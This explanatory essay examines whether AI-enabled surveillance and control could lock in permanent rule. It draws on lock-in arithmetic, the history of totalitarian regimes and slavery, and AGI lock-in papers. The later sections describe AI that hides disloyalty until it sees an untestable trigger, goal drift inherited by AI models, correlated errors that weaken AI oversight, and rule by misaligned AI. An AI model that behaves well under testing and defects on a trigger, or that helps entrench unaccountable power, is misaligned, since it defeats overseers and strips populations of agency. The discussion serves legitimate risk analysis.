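# Can technological control of populations permanently end human agency?

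## What would it mean for human agency to be lost permanently?

Technological control of a population is the use of surveillance, automated force and artificial intelligence (AI) to stop people from changing how they are governed. The controller may be a ruler, a ruling group or, in more speculative accounts, a system of machines. Many governments already use some of these tools, such as face recognition and crime-prediction software. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked whether such control could become so complete that no later generation could undo it.

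Writers on the subject fear three outcomes. Under lasting authoritarian rule, people go about their lives but have no say in who governs them. Under enslavement, they also lose control of their labour and bodies. In extinction, no one is left. Opinions on the danger differ widely. One expert canvassed by Pew Research Center (2023) called the power of AI "irresistible for gaining and maintaining power", and the most extreme writers hold that humanity will inevitably face total control, enslavement or extinction. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI would make near-permanent institutions feasible, but mostly leaves aside how likely they are. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes up the economist Bryan Caplan's worry that a global totalitarian regime could last for an extremely long time. *Stable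 totalitarianism: an overview*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers such a regime possible but not particularly likely. Sceptics reply that societies have always changed and will continue to do so.

### Agency and its loss

Meaningful agency is the real ability of people, alone and together, to change how they are governed and how they live. Rights that exist only on paper do not count, such as a vote in an election whose result the ruling party has already fixed. People can have agency without supervising everything that affects them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, tie agency to a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They leave open how this influence is distributed among people. The distribution matters most when one group controls another, because a dictator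 with a loyal robot army has a great deal of agency while the subjects may have none.

Sienicki and Sienicki also keep apart how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it for good. They write H for present influence, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They write Q for the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given some hazardous process:

Q = P(not E | F)

F is the process, such as automating a country's police and army, and E is the permanent loss of agency. H has no agreed units, and any value for Q depends on the time span and on assumptions about what could happen. One can be high while the other is low. An occupied country has a very low H, but its Q may be high if its allies are winning the war. A prosperous democracy that hands its army, police and courts to automated systems one by one, each time for a sensible reason, may keep a high H for decades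 while its Q falls.

On this account, agency is permanently lost only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Extinction meets this condition because nobody is left to exercise influence, and it requires no further effort to maintain. Domination lasts only if people or machines keep preventing or defeating opposition, year after year. Its victims may also be numerous and materially well off, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, so population and income figures would not reveal the loss.

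Oppression can be nearly total and still be temporary. If a population has not regained its freedom after sixty years, that shows only that sixty years were not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who calls a loss of agency irreversible to explain what would keep people from ever regaining it.

People who voluntarily delegate decisions to pilots, doctors or fund managers keep their agency as long as they can dismiss the delegate or change the terms. In everyday usage, "loss of agency" has a looser meaning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes under "loss of human agency and autonomy" people who delegate key decisions to AI and come to feel disempowered or grow mentally feeble. One anonymous expert in the survey described frequent minor harms from captured attention and default settings, and estimated a 10% chance of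 catastrophe on present trends, or 5% with pragmatic precautions, citing gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. Such a broad category is reasonable for a survey of AI risks, but ratings of it are not estimates of the chance of permanent subjection.

### Lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by what an exceptionally well-informed observer could predict. An important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if this observer would have been notably uncertain about it before then, but afterwards would see a real chance of only a much smaller set of possibilities. Human extinction is one example. Another would be independent expeditions leaving to settle space in different directions, if this made coordination among them permanently infeasible.

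The philosopher Toby Ord used "lock-in" in *The Precipice* (2020) for a condition in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid the phrase "almost impossible to change" because it raises the question of who is unable to change them. A machine designed to dislike reform might have the power to reform but never use it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the point to rulers who could change their minds and alter society but won't. He counts these among the central cases of lock-in, and accepts that there is no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker forms of lasting influence, since nobody has defined how much uncertainty is "notable".

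Lock-in does not necessarily destroy agency. A society might make its institutions stable against everything except the decisions of its voters, which would lock in their agency. MacAskill also describes a harder case, in which a ruler with the technology to design the next generation produces subjects who endorse the regime, and so does not need to watch anyone. Those subjects would not feel oppressed, but it is hard to say they could really change their government if someone chose their preferences so that they would never want to. Readers who think contentment is enough will disagree.

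### The arithmetic of permanence

A hazard rate is the chance that something, such as a person's life or a regime, ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six to seven years. This is why few people live past 100.

A regime with a constant 2% chance of ending each year has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of lasting 50 years and about a two-in-a-billion chance (0.98^1000) of lasting 1,000 years.

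The 2% is close to the historical rate. *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) used yearly scores of countries' political systems from 1800 to 2018 and estimated that a full autocracy has a 97.5% chance of keeping the lowest score for another year. The median time until such a country becomes a democracy is 69 years, which is longer than the yearly figure suggests because many departures from the lowest score are small steps. The scores describe the form of government rather than who leads it, which suits the question of agency because subjects may gain nothing when one dictator overthrows another.

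If the hazard starts at 2% a year and halves every decade, the total risk over all time is about the same as for 20 years at 2%. Ten years at 1% carry about as much risk as five at 2%, ten years at 0.5% about as much as two and a half, and the sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … approaches 20. The regime's chance of never ending is therefore about 0.98^20, or two-thirds. (If the hazard declines smoothly rather than in steps, the chance is about three-quarters.) In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it takes for anything to survive forever, Eubanks (2008) calls the equivalent period, here 20 years, the "years at risk".

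Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general condition. They apply it to the survival of civilisation, but the mathematics is the same for a regime. If δ(t) is the hazard at time t, the probability of surviving forever is

S = exp(−∫ δ(t) dt), with the integral taken from now to infinity.

This exceeds zero only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. The total is infinite if the hazard falls too slowly, or if it falls quickly but towards some small fixed risk, such as the comet strike that Eubanks uses as an example. The table shows five worked cases.

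| Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 36% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 37% | 0 |
| 2% in the first decade, a half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 63% | 35% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every decade | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| 2%, halving every decade, plus a constant 0.1% | 64% | 25% | 0 |

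Permanence therefore requires a hazard that keeps shrinking, and strength alone does not provide one. A regime with a constant annual hazard of 0.1% would be sturdier than almost any in history, but it would still fall eventually. Eventual collapse may be little comfort to the people living under a regime. At a constant annual hazard of one in 100,000, a regime has a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The term "stable totalitarianism" is therefore best kept for near-complete control that lasts many centuries or forever.

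A regime's long life is also poor evidence that its hazard has been falling. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that things with longer pasts can have longer expected futures even when every hazard is constant, if the observer is unsure how large the hazard is. If half of all new regimes have a hazard of 5% a year and half have a hazard of 0.5%, the average hazard at the start is 2.75%. After 50 years, most of the high-hazard regimes have gone and the average among the survivors is about 0.9%, even though no individual regime's hazard has changed.

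Forecasters have a related difficulty. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) uses models that divide countries into those at risk of an irregular change of leader and those immune from it, but the immune group is an assumption of the model. In histories that begin in 1955, a truly immune country looks much the same as one with a very small risk.

### Equilibrium and absorbing state

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Driving on the left is an equilibrium where everyone else does it. Obedience to a hated government can be one too. Each person stays quiet because a lone protester goes to prison, although all of them might gain by protesting together. Equilibria can last a long time, but people can leave them by changing together, as Sweden did when it switched its traffic from the left to the right on a single morning in 1967.

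An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as death. Klimm gives a simple example, with invented numbers, of a system that has no absorbing state. Out of every 100 autocracies, 70 are still autocracies a year later, 20 have become mixed regimes and 10 have become democracies. Out of 100 mixed regimes, 50 stay mixed, 40 become autocracies and 10 become democracies. Out of 100 democracies, 90 remain democracies and 10 become mixed. Countries never stop moving between the three, but the proportions settle at 50% democracies, about 31% autocracies and 19% mixed regimes.

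If the only assumption changed is that an autocracy never becomes anything else, every country ends as an autocracy, and a democracy takes 15 years on average to become one, even though its own yearly risks are the same. The long-run outcome therefore depends heavily on whether there is a real absorbing state, meaning one that a society never leaves. Some writers argue that societies must end in one. Klimm's historical estimates cannot settle this, because the method gives every transition a small positive probability, including those never observed, and so rules out absorbing states by assumption. The long record of upheaval does not settle it either. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval is compatible with a permanent final state, but not that history has one.

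### Four claims and the evidence they need

Arguments about technology and control often confuse four claims: that technology helps rulers, that it could make their rule permanent, that it probably will, and that it must. Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one, and showing that permanent rule is not inevitable does not show that it is impossible.

Evidence that technology helps rulers must show that it makes control cheaper or makes rulers less likely to lose power, after accounting for what their opponents gain from the same tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems in use under different kinds of government, lists cheaper monitoring and repression of dissent among the main risks. It treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can appear under any regime, so democracies can supply evidence too. But even technology that helps rulers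 a great deal can fall far short of making their control permanent. If it cut a regime's yearly chance of losing power from 2% to 1%, the regime's expected life would double, but its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be only about one in 23,000.

Anyone who claims that technology could make rule permanent has to go through the ways regimes end and explain how each risk would shrink and keep shrinking. They need not show that anyone will try to make their rule permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this kind of case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A critic can respond by finding a risk that no technology removes. Even a small one would rule out strict permanence, though perhaps not a reign of ten thousand years.

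The claim that technological control will probably end human agency permanently depends on the probability of a chain of events. Some group must acquire the means, want to use them in this way, overcome its rivals and then build something that lasts. If each of these four steps had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chain would have a 24% chance. *Stable totalitarianism: an overview* casts doubt on the claim that this will probably happen, because a regime trying to make its rule permanent would face serious technical problems as well as resistance.

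The "must" claim is by far the hardest to defend, because its defenders have to show that no other arrangement can last. One workable design for a lasting free society would refute it. Neither the power of the technology nor the desire for it is enough to prove the claim. Even if every government, company and party found AI as irresistible as the Pew Research Center respondent believes, they would be competing with one another for power, and competitors can hold each other in check.

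## Why did past systems of total control end?

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, including what they believe. The historian Richard Pipes listed their usual features: an all-embracing official ideology, a single party under one leader, police terror, a centrally run economy, and party control of the armed forces and the media. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand obedience but leave more of private life alone. Most of the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century have fallen or become milder, which may suggest that total control cannot last.

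| Regime | In power | Years | What ended or eased total control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 12 | Military defeat |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | 74 | Stalin's death in 1953 eased the terror; the state broke up under a reforming leader |
| Communist China | 1949–today | 77 so far | Mao's death in 1976; the party still rules |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975–1979 | Under 4 | Invasion by Vietnam |
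| North Korea | 1948–today | 78 so far | Nothing yet |

Soviet rule lasted 74 years, from the Bolshevik seizure of power in November 1917 to the dissolution of the Soviet Union in December 1991, though 80,000 Hours gives the figure as 79. Control was total for less time than that. The harshest period ended with Stalin's death, after about 35 years, and China's ended with Mao's, after about 27.

### War and succession

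In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that some of these regimes ended because they lost wars, and others because power passed to leaders who no longer wanted to rule in the old way.

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a system of total control ended by defeat in war. Caplan argues that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and would probably have ruled for life had he pursued a less aggressive foreign policy. The aggression was his own choice, since his generals favoured more caution. Some of those officers did try to kill him in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war. A stronger objection is that conquest was central to Nazi ideology, so the regime's destruction in war was less of an accident than Caplan suggests.

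The Soviet Union and China were less expansionist, and Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their successors then changed course. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some critics of Stalin publish. The colleagues who removed him stopped public discussion of the party's past crimes but did not bring back mass killing. As the leadership aged, the party found it harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms grew beyond his control. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union followed two years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle, returned farming to private hands in practice and made ideology much less important in daily life.

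Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders, who could have carried on, were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects economic failure as the explanation because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided collapse if the party had considered only hardliners for the top job, and that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing Deng.

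### The totalitarian dilemma

Caplan attributes the successors' change of heart mainly to the existence of freer countries. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand, so doubt spread at the top of the party, where it was most dangerous.

A regime can keep its future leaders loyal by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian states are poor at developing new ideas, and one that cannot borrow them from abroad falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to remove it at little risk to themselves. The regime therefore needs both isolation, to secure its succession, and foreign contact, to keep up with its rivals. According to Caplan, authoritarian governments face only a weak form of this problem, because many of them deliver a reasonable standard of living and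 their officials have less reason to become disillusioned when they travel.

The dilemma disappears if there are no freer countries. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better life was possible. Caplan believes a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth-century world, though one of those states might liberalise and make the others look bad.

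North Korea is an awkward case for this theory because it has fallen far behind South Korea, yet its regime has survived two father-to-son successions. Caplan expected isolation to prolong a regime by a few generations, so 78 years does not refute him. But North Korea now has nuclear weapons, which make an invasion extremely risky even for a much richer enemy. If a backward state can deter its neighbours indefinitely, isolation is much less dangerous to it than Caplan assumed.

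### How long autocracies last

Five regimes are too few for statistics, and Caplan treats the linked collapses of the Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. There are better figures for autocracies in general. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records the start and end of 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders. By this definition, Iran has had two autocratic regimes since 1925, a monarchy until 1979 and rule by clerics since then.

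The median regime in the data lasted 14 years, but the median for regimes run by the military or a single strongman was 8. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of ending each year, and monarchies about 2%. If those rates stayed constant, half of military regimes would end within five years and half of monarchies within 34.

The end of a regime often brought its subjects no freedom, because more than half of the breakdowns led to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of all leadership changes, including those that left the regime in place, produced a democracy. When Geddes and her co-authors used a standard index of democracy to measure unbroken stretches of autocracy, the median rose to 28 years. This longer figure matters more for people who want a say in how they are governed.

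*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) reports that 71% of regimes that came to power through violent social revolution, such as those in Russia and China, lasted at least thirty years, against 19% of other authoritarian regimes. An earlier paper by the same researchers and two colleagues, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The durability of violent revolution* (2020), attributes their durability to the wars and invasions they tend to face early on. These threats produce a united party and a loyal security force, and destroy rival centres of power. Even so, a 71% survival rate over thirty years implies a risk of collapse of about 1.1% a year. At that constant rate, a regime would have about a 1 in 90,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

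A leader's death rarely brings down an autocracy. *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016) summarises Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. Elites usually have good reason to agree on a replacement quickly, because infighting would endanger their privileges. The regime collapsed in 22% of cases where the ruler had governed without a strong party or military institution, compared with 6% of other cases.

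These results are compatible with Caplan's view because they measure whether a regime survives, not how people live under it. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China both survived their leaders' deaths, so both count as intact, even though life under them changed a great deal. There is also broader evidence that an autocrat's death can change what a government does. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2004) used deaths in office as a natural experiment, since their timing is more or less random. It found that individual leaders affect economic growth, especially in autocracies, and that growth tends to improve after an autocrat dies. Succession can therefore lead to milder rule, but it seldom lets a population choose its rulers.

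### Why fear of revolution rarely restrains dictators

The economist Ludwig von Mises held that dictators must follow public opinion much as elected politicians do, because an angry majority will overthrow them. Caplan disputes this in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007). His main counter-example is Stalin's seizure of the farms. Most Soviet citizens were farmers and the policy was extremely unpopular, but between 1928 and 1933 Stalin eliminated nearly all private agriculture. Millions of people died as a result, yet Stalin ruled for another twenty years.

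Caplan gives several reasons why subjects who hate a regime may still not rebel. The first, from the economist Gordon Tullock, is that one more rebel runs a large personal risk but hardly changes the outcome. An extra rebel might raise the chance of success from 0.53278 to 0.53279, an increase of one in 100,000. If that rebel faces a 1% chance of being killed, joining makes sense only if they value victory a thousand times as much as their own life. People who care only about themselves will therefore stay at home, even if they all want the ruler gone.

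Even when people know that most others also want a dictator gone, somebody has to move first, and a careful dictator punishes first movers harshly. Revolution can also be too dangerous to attempt even when it is sure to succeed. If overthrowing a ruler carried a 10% risk of death for each citizen, people would put up with any abuse that seemed less bad than that risk. Voters can remove a government by going to a polling station, so elected leaders have far less room to ignore them.

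This reasoning implies that revolutions should hardly ever happen, yet some do. Tullock believed that most supposed popular uprisings were fights between rival elites, and he accepted that a few people will risk their lives for others, particularly for religious reasons. A regime is in most danger from its subjects when its leaders have become unwilling to kill. Crowds mattered in Eastern Europe in 1989, but the governments they faced could also no longer count on Soviet troops, because Gorbachev had made clear that he would not send any.

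### Subordination that lasted for centuries

Rulers without modern technology have kept large populations in subjection for far longer than any totalitarian party has held power. The Greek city-state of Sparta conquered neighbouring Messenia around 700 BC and made its people helots, a class of forced labourers who farmed the land for Spartan citizens. The poet Tyrtaeus wrote that the Messenians had to hand over half their harvest. Helots heavily outnumbered their masters. According to the historian Herodotus, seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC.

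Sparta used terror to control the helots. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, wrote that Sparta's magistrates formally declared war on the helots every year, so that killing one brought no religious guilt. Young Spartans went into the countryside with daggers and murdered helots at night. Thucydides wrote that the Spartans once invited the helots to name those who had served best in war, promised them freedom, and then secretly killed about 2,000 of them, reasoning that the first to claim freedom would be the first to rebel. All these writers were outsiders, and Plutarch lived centuries later, so the details may be exaggerated.

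The helots revolted after an earthquake in about 464 BC, and Messenian rebels held a mountain stronghold for several years before leaving under a truce. But it took a foreign army to end Messenia's subjection, which lasted some 330 years. Thebes defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC, then invaded Spartan territory and freed the Messenians. By then Sparta was weak, partly because its citizen body had shrunk from about 8,000 men to perhaps a thousand. In Sparta's home region of Laconia, helotage survived into the second century BC.

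Hereditary slavery in Korea lasted even longer. A law of 1039 gave the children of slaves to their mother's owner, and for long periods afterward one enslaved parent was enough to make a child a slave. Historians commonly estimate that slaves, known as *nobi*, made up around 30% of the population at times between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. Many lived apart from their owners, farmed for themselves and paid a fixed tribute, so some scholars compare them to serfs. Deeds and government registers recorded who owned whom, and owners and officials hunted down runaways.

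Korean slavery declined gradually, and the state abolished it in stages. Slaves ran away in growing numbers, and the government had reason to want fewer slaves because it drew its taxes and soldiers mainly from free commoners. In 1801 the court freed about 66,000 government slaves and burned their registers. It ended hereditary slavery in 1886, and a reform government backed by Japanese troops abolished slavery altogether in 1894.

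These cases are extreme, and they are well known partly because they lasted so long. Control was not total, since helots and *nobi* had families and communities of their own, and many *nobi* escaped. Still, they show that people do not always throw off their oppressors within a few generations. Comparing these systems with totalitarian regimes also helps explain why those regimes were fragile. Thousands of households profited directly from helots or slaves and passed that interest on to their children, so the system did not depend on one leader's choice of successor. The masters did not need to convert anyone to an ideology. Slavery was common in neighbouring societies, so members of the ruling class rarely saw a foreign example that made their own system look shameful or backward.

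### Was the short life of totalitarianism inherent or accidental?

Caplan leans towards the view that past systems of total control ended early through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, though he accepts that succession was a fundamental difficulty. He reasons that later rulers could learn from such mistakes, whereas total control would pose no threat to the long-term future if it inevitably destroyed itself.

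Nothing suggests that misery alone brings down totalitarian regimes, and subordination can last for centuries. But a regime that depends on the convictions of a few people at the top is vulnerable whenever those people are replaced, and the presence of richer and freer countries makes it more vulnerable. Twentieth-century totalitarianism had both weaknesses because of how it organised power and because of the world around it, and either could change. Caplan worries most about technologies that would solve the succession problem and about moves towards world government.

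Caplan puts the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years, and then last for 1,000 years or more, at 5%. He admits that this personal judgement involves guesswork, but offers it because explicit numbers make disagreements clearer. He also wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea. Spread evenly, 5% over 1,000 years is about 0.5% per century. 80,000 Hours made its own rough calculation and reached a similar figure of below 1% for roughly the next century, although it had in mind regimes that last many millennia.

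Caplan's 5% estimate depends heavily on whether the world unites politically. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease over the 1,000 years, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality would change the estimate less, to 3% if parents controlled its use and to 10% if governments regulated it extensively. If a world totalitarian government requires there to be only one country, these estimates imply a 20% chance of unification (0.05 / 0.25), so someone who accepts the rest of Caplan's reasoning but thinks unification is only half as likely would estimate 2.5%.

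## How could technology let a regime last indefinitely?

To last indefinitely, a regime would have to remove the dangers that ended earlier ones, such as defeat in war, coups and changes of leader, and keep them from returning. In *AGI and Lock-in*, published by Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime with AGI could keep an exact record of its goals, build AI systems that pursue them faithfully, stop those systems from changing as they learn, and fend off rivals and natural disasters. They think such a regime could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

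Their argument has three conditions. The regime must be able to align its AI, which means getting it to pursue the aims its owner intends. The regime must also have military and economic power that nobody can contest, and it must want to keep that power. They claim only that lock-in would be feasible under these conditions, not that anyone will meet them.

### Rulers who do not die

The most direct way to avoid a succession problem is for the ruler to stay alive. Several have tried, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese emperors drank elixirs of immortality, some of which probably contained lead. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, funded longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state money on a longevity project that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

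Even an anti-aging treatment that worked might change less than these rulers hoped. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Presumably most lose power before old age can kill them. Long-lived rulers may also change their minds. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that people's values shift over their lifetimes. He adds that the values of firms, cities and nations often change greatly, even though these have no natural lifespan.

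A ruler could instead leave power to an AI system. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, contrasts digital rulers with North Korea's leaders, who differed from one another in personality, health and competence.

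Copies of Stalin might not get along, however, and a government made up of them could be as murderous as his own. Finnveden and his co-authors note that people want things for themselves, so each copy might pursue its own interests at the expense of the others. They therefore expect purpose-built AI to be a more reliable successor than a copied human mind.

### Why storage is the easy part

Constitutions and scriptures preserve their writers' words, but nobody can ask dead writers about a new problem. A regime with AGI could store a whole mind, such as an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the regime's founders. Officials could start it up centuries later and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

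Computers can protect such a record from damage by keeping several copies and trusting the majority. Suppose there are three copies of a piece of data, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in a given period. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail. If p is the chance that one copy fails, the chance that the vote fails is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of being damaged in a given period, a majority vote among three copies fails in about three periods in a million. With five copies, it fails in about one period in a hundred million. The system repairs any damaged copy after each vote, so errors do not build up.

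Finnveden worked through a more realistic case in a 2022 online discussion of the Forethought paper, estimating how much extra space it would take to keep a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory and assumed daily repairs. With one copy, each bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving. Three copies leave about a million errors, and five give a 99.99% chance of none. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, to guard against earthquakes or careless staff, would take 25 times the original space. That would be a lot of extra storage if a society kept everything this way, but little for a few crucial files.

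The calculation assumes that someone keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out machines. It also does not show whether the stored mind will still be useful. Hanson objects that software "consistently rots", even though it is immortal in principle. Programs usually rot because the machines and other programs around them change, so copying their code perfectly does not prevent it. A regime has to adapt to a changing world, so it needs AI systems that learn.

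### Building AI that stays loyal

Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that people know more about controlling each other than about controlling AI. But they think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. Its AI would only need to be about as capable as people. Without competitors, the regime could use slow and wasteful methods, such as spending years studying the inner workings of a single system. The alignment would not have to be perfect either, because a ruler might prefer an AI that shared most of his values to a line of human heirs who might share few of them.

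The regime could also test its AI far more thoroughly than it could test an official, by running thousands of copies through simulated crises and looking for signs of disloyalty. But some situations are impossible to simulate. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw, for example, the factors of a number too large for its testers to factor. Two proposed safeguards are to place AI under extra supervision whenever something so unprecedented appears, and to develop tools that read its intentions directly from its internal computations.

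Much of this advantage depends on the regime having already won. A government that is still racing its rivals cannot spend years examining each AI system, so it may have to win power with AI it does not fully understand. If that AI had other aims, the ruler would lose control along with everyone else. The paper considers failed alignment more likely to lead to rule by misaligned AI than to a return to ordinary politics. Failed alignment would therefore defeat the ruler's plan but might not protect anyone's agency.

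### Drift and its remedies

Error correction keeps a program running as written. It cannot prevent changes that come from running correctly, and an AI system that learns is supposed to change. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AI values are too, new experience could shift them. A goal's meaning can also become unclear. After three centuries of splits and mergers, a system ordered to protect "the Party" might have to decide which organisation that is.

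*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small-scale version of this problem. AI models managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from others pressed them to put the environment first. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. In some runs, models bought the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. In another test, two models kept pursuing the original goal after it was reversed partway through. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and 30 steps is a very short time compared with a century of government. But the experiments show that a system can keep to its goal when working alone and still adopt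 a predecessor's drift from its records.

Finnveden and his co-authors propose several ways to limit drift, and a regime would pay something for each.

The simplest way to prevent drift is to reset AI systems often to a state the regime has tested. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a regime that keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replaces its AI workforce with fresh copies. But a system that loses its memory every week cannot run a long investigation or build up experience with a foreign government. If it reads its predecessor's notes to catch up, it may also inherit the predecessor's drift, as the share-trading models did.

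For important decisions, the regime could start up an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask for its judgement. This copy would know nothing of recent history, so somebody would have to brief it, and the choice of facts could influence its answer. One proposal is to brief several copies in different ways and let them argue. That takes time, and it doesn't settle what to do if the original copy disagrees with a more experienced one. The experienced one may have drifted, or it may have learned something important. Which one to trust depends on what the founders wanted, and they may never have considered the question.

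Voting among many AI systems with slightly different experiences would remove random drift. It multiplies the computing required, and it fails if most of the systems drift in the same direction.

The most drastic remedy is for a regime to forbid its AI systems to think about philosophy, or to halt technological progress altogether, so that the systems never meet a situation its founders did not foresee. The regime would give up growth and perhaps its long-term survival, since it might never develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Like Caplan's isolated dictatorships, it would also be in danger from any rival that kept inventing. In the online discussion, Finnveden said that confining AI so narrowly could work but seemed like a bad idea.

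The paper concludes that it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal drift it wanted to avoid. This conclusion and the one about alignment are less certain than those about storage and defence, because the paper has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

### Errors that every copy shares

Majority voting works well only when the copies make their mistakes independently. Suppose again that each copy errs once in a thousand periods, but that one error in ten strikes all the copies together. A vote among three copies now fails about 100 times in a million periods instead of three. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the shared errors would still strike all of them.

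In the discussion of the Forethought paper, the computer scientist Wei Dai gave an example of how a society's AI systems could all miss the same error. One AI finds what looks like a better way to pursue the society's fixed goal. The argument for it is wrong, but none of the systems notices because they all share the flaw in reasoning that makes it seem right. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to block every such argument. Finnveden largely agreed that this would be an open problem for any society that keeps thinking about its values. He replied that such a society could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument, or it could be extremely cautious about what it let most of its AI systems think about.

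Current AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more alike among models from the same developer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used a mathematical model calibrated on 28 language models to show that shared errors leave some risk of failure however large the committee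 grows.

A regime that relied on copies of one loyal AI would be particularly vulnerable. It could instead use AIs of several different designs, but it would have to align each one, and they might come to disagree about who should rule. However, these studies measured wrong answers to questions, not disloyalty, which is much more dangerous to a regime.

Drift in the values of a regime's AI systems would not necessarily free its subjects. The systems might gradually abandon the founder's ideology and still control the population, much as a dynasty can change its religion and keep the throne. Subjects would regain agency only if the drift made the AI more likely to share power or less able to hold it. Any large drift would be a failure for a ruler who wants one set of values to last forever, but the regime's subjects may notice little difference.

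### Disasters and rivals

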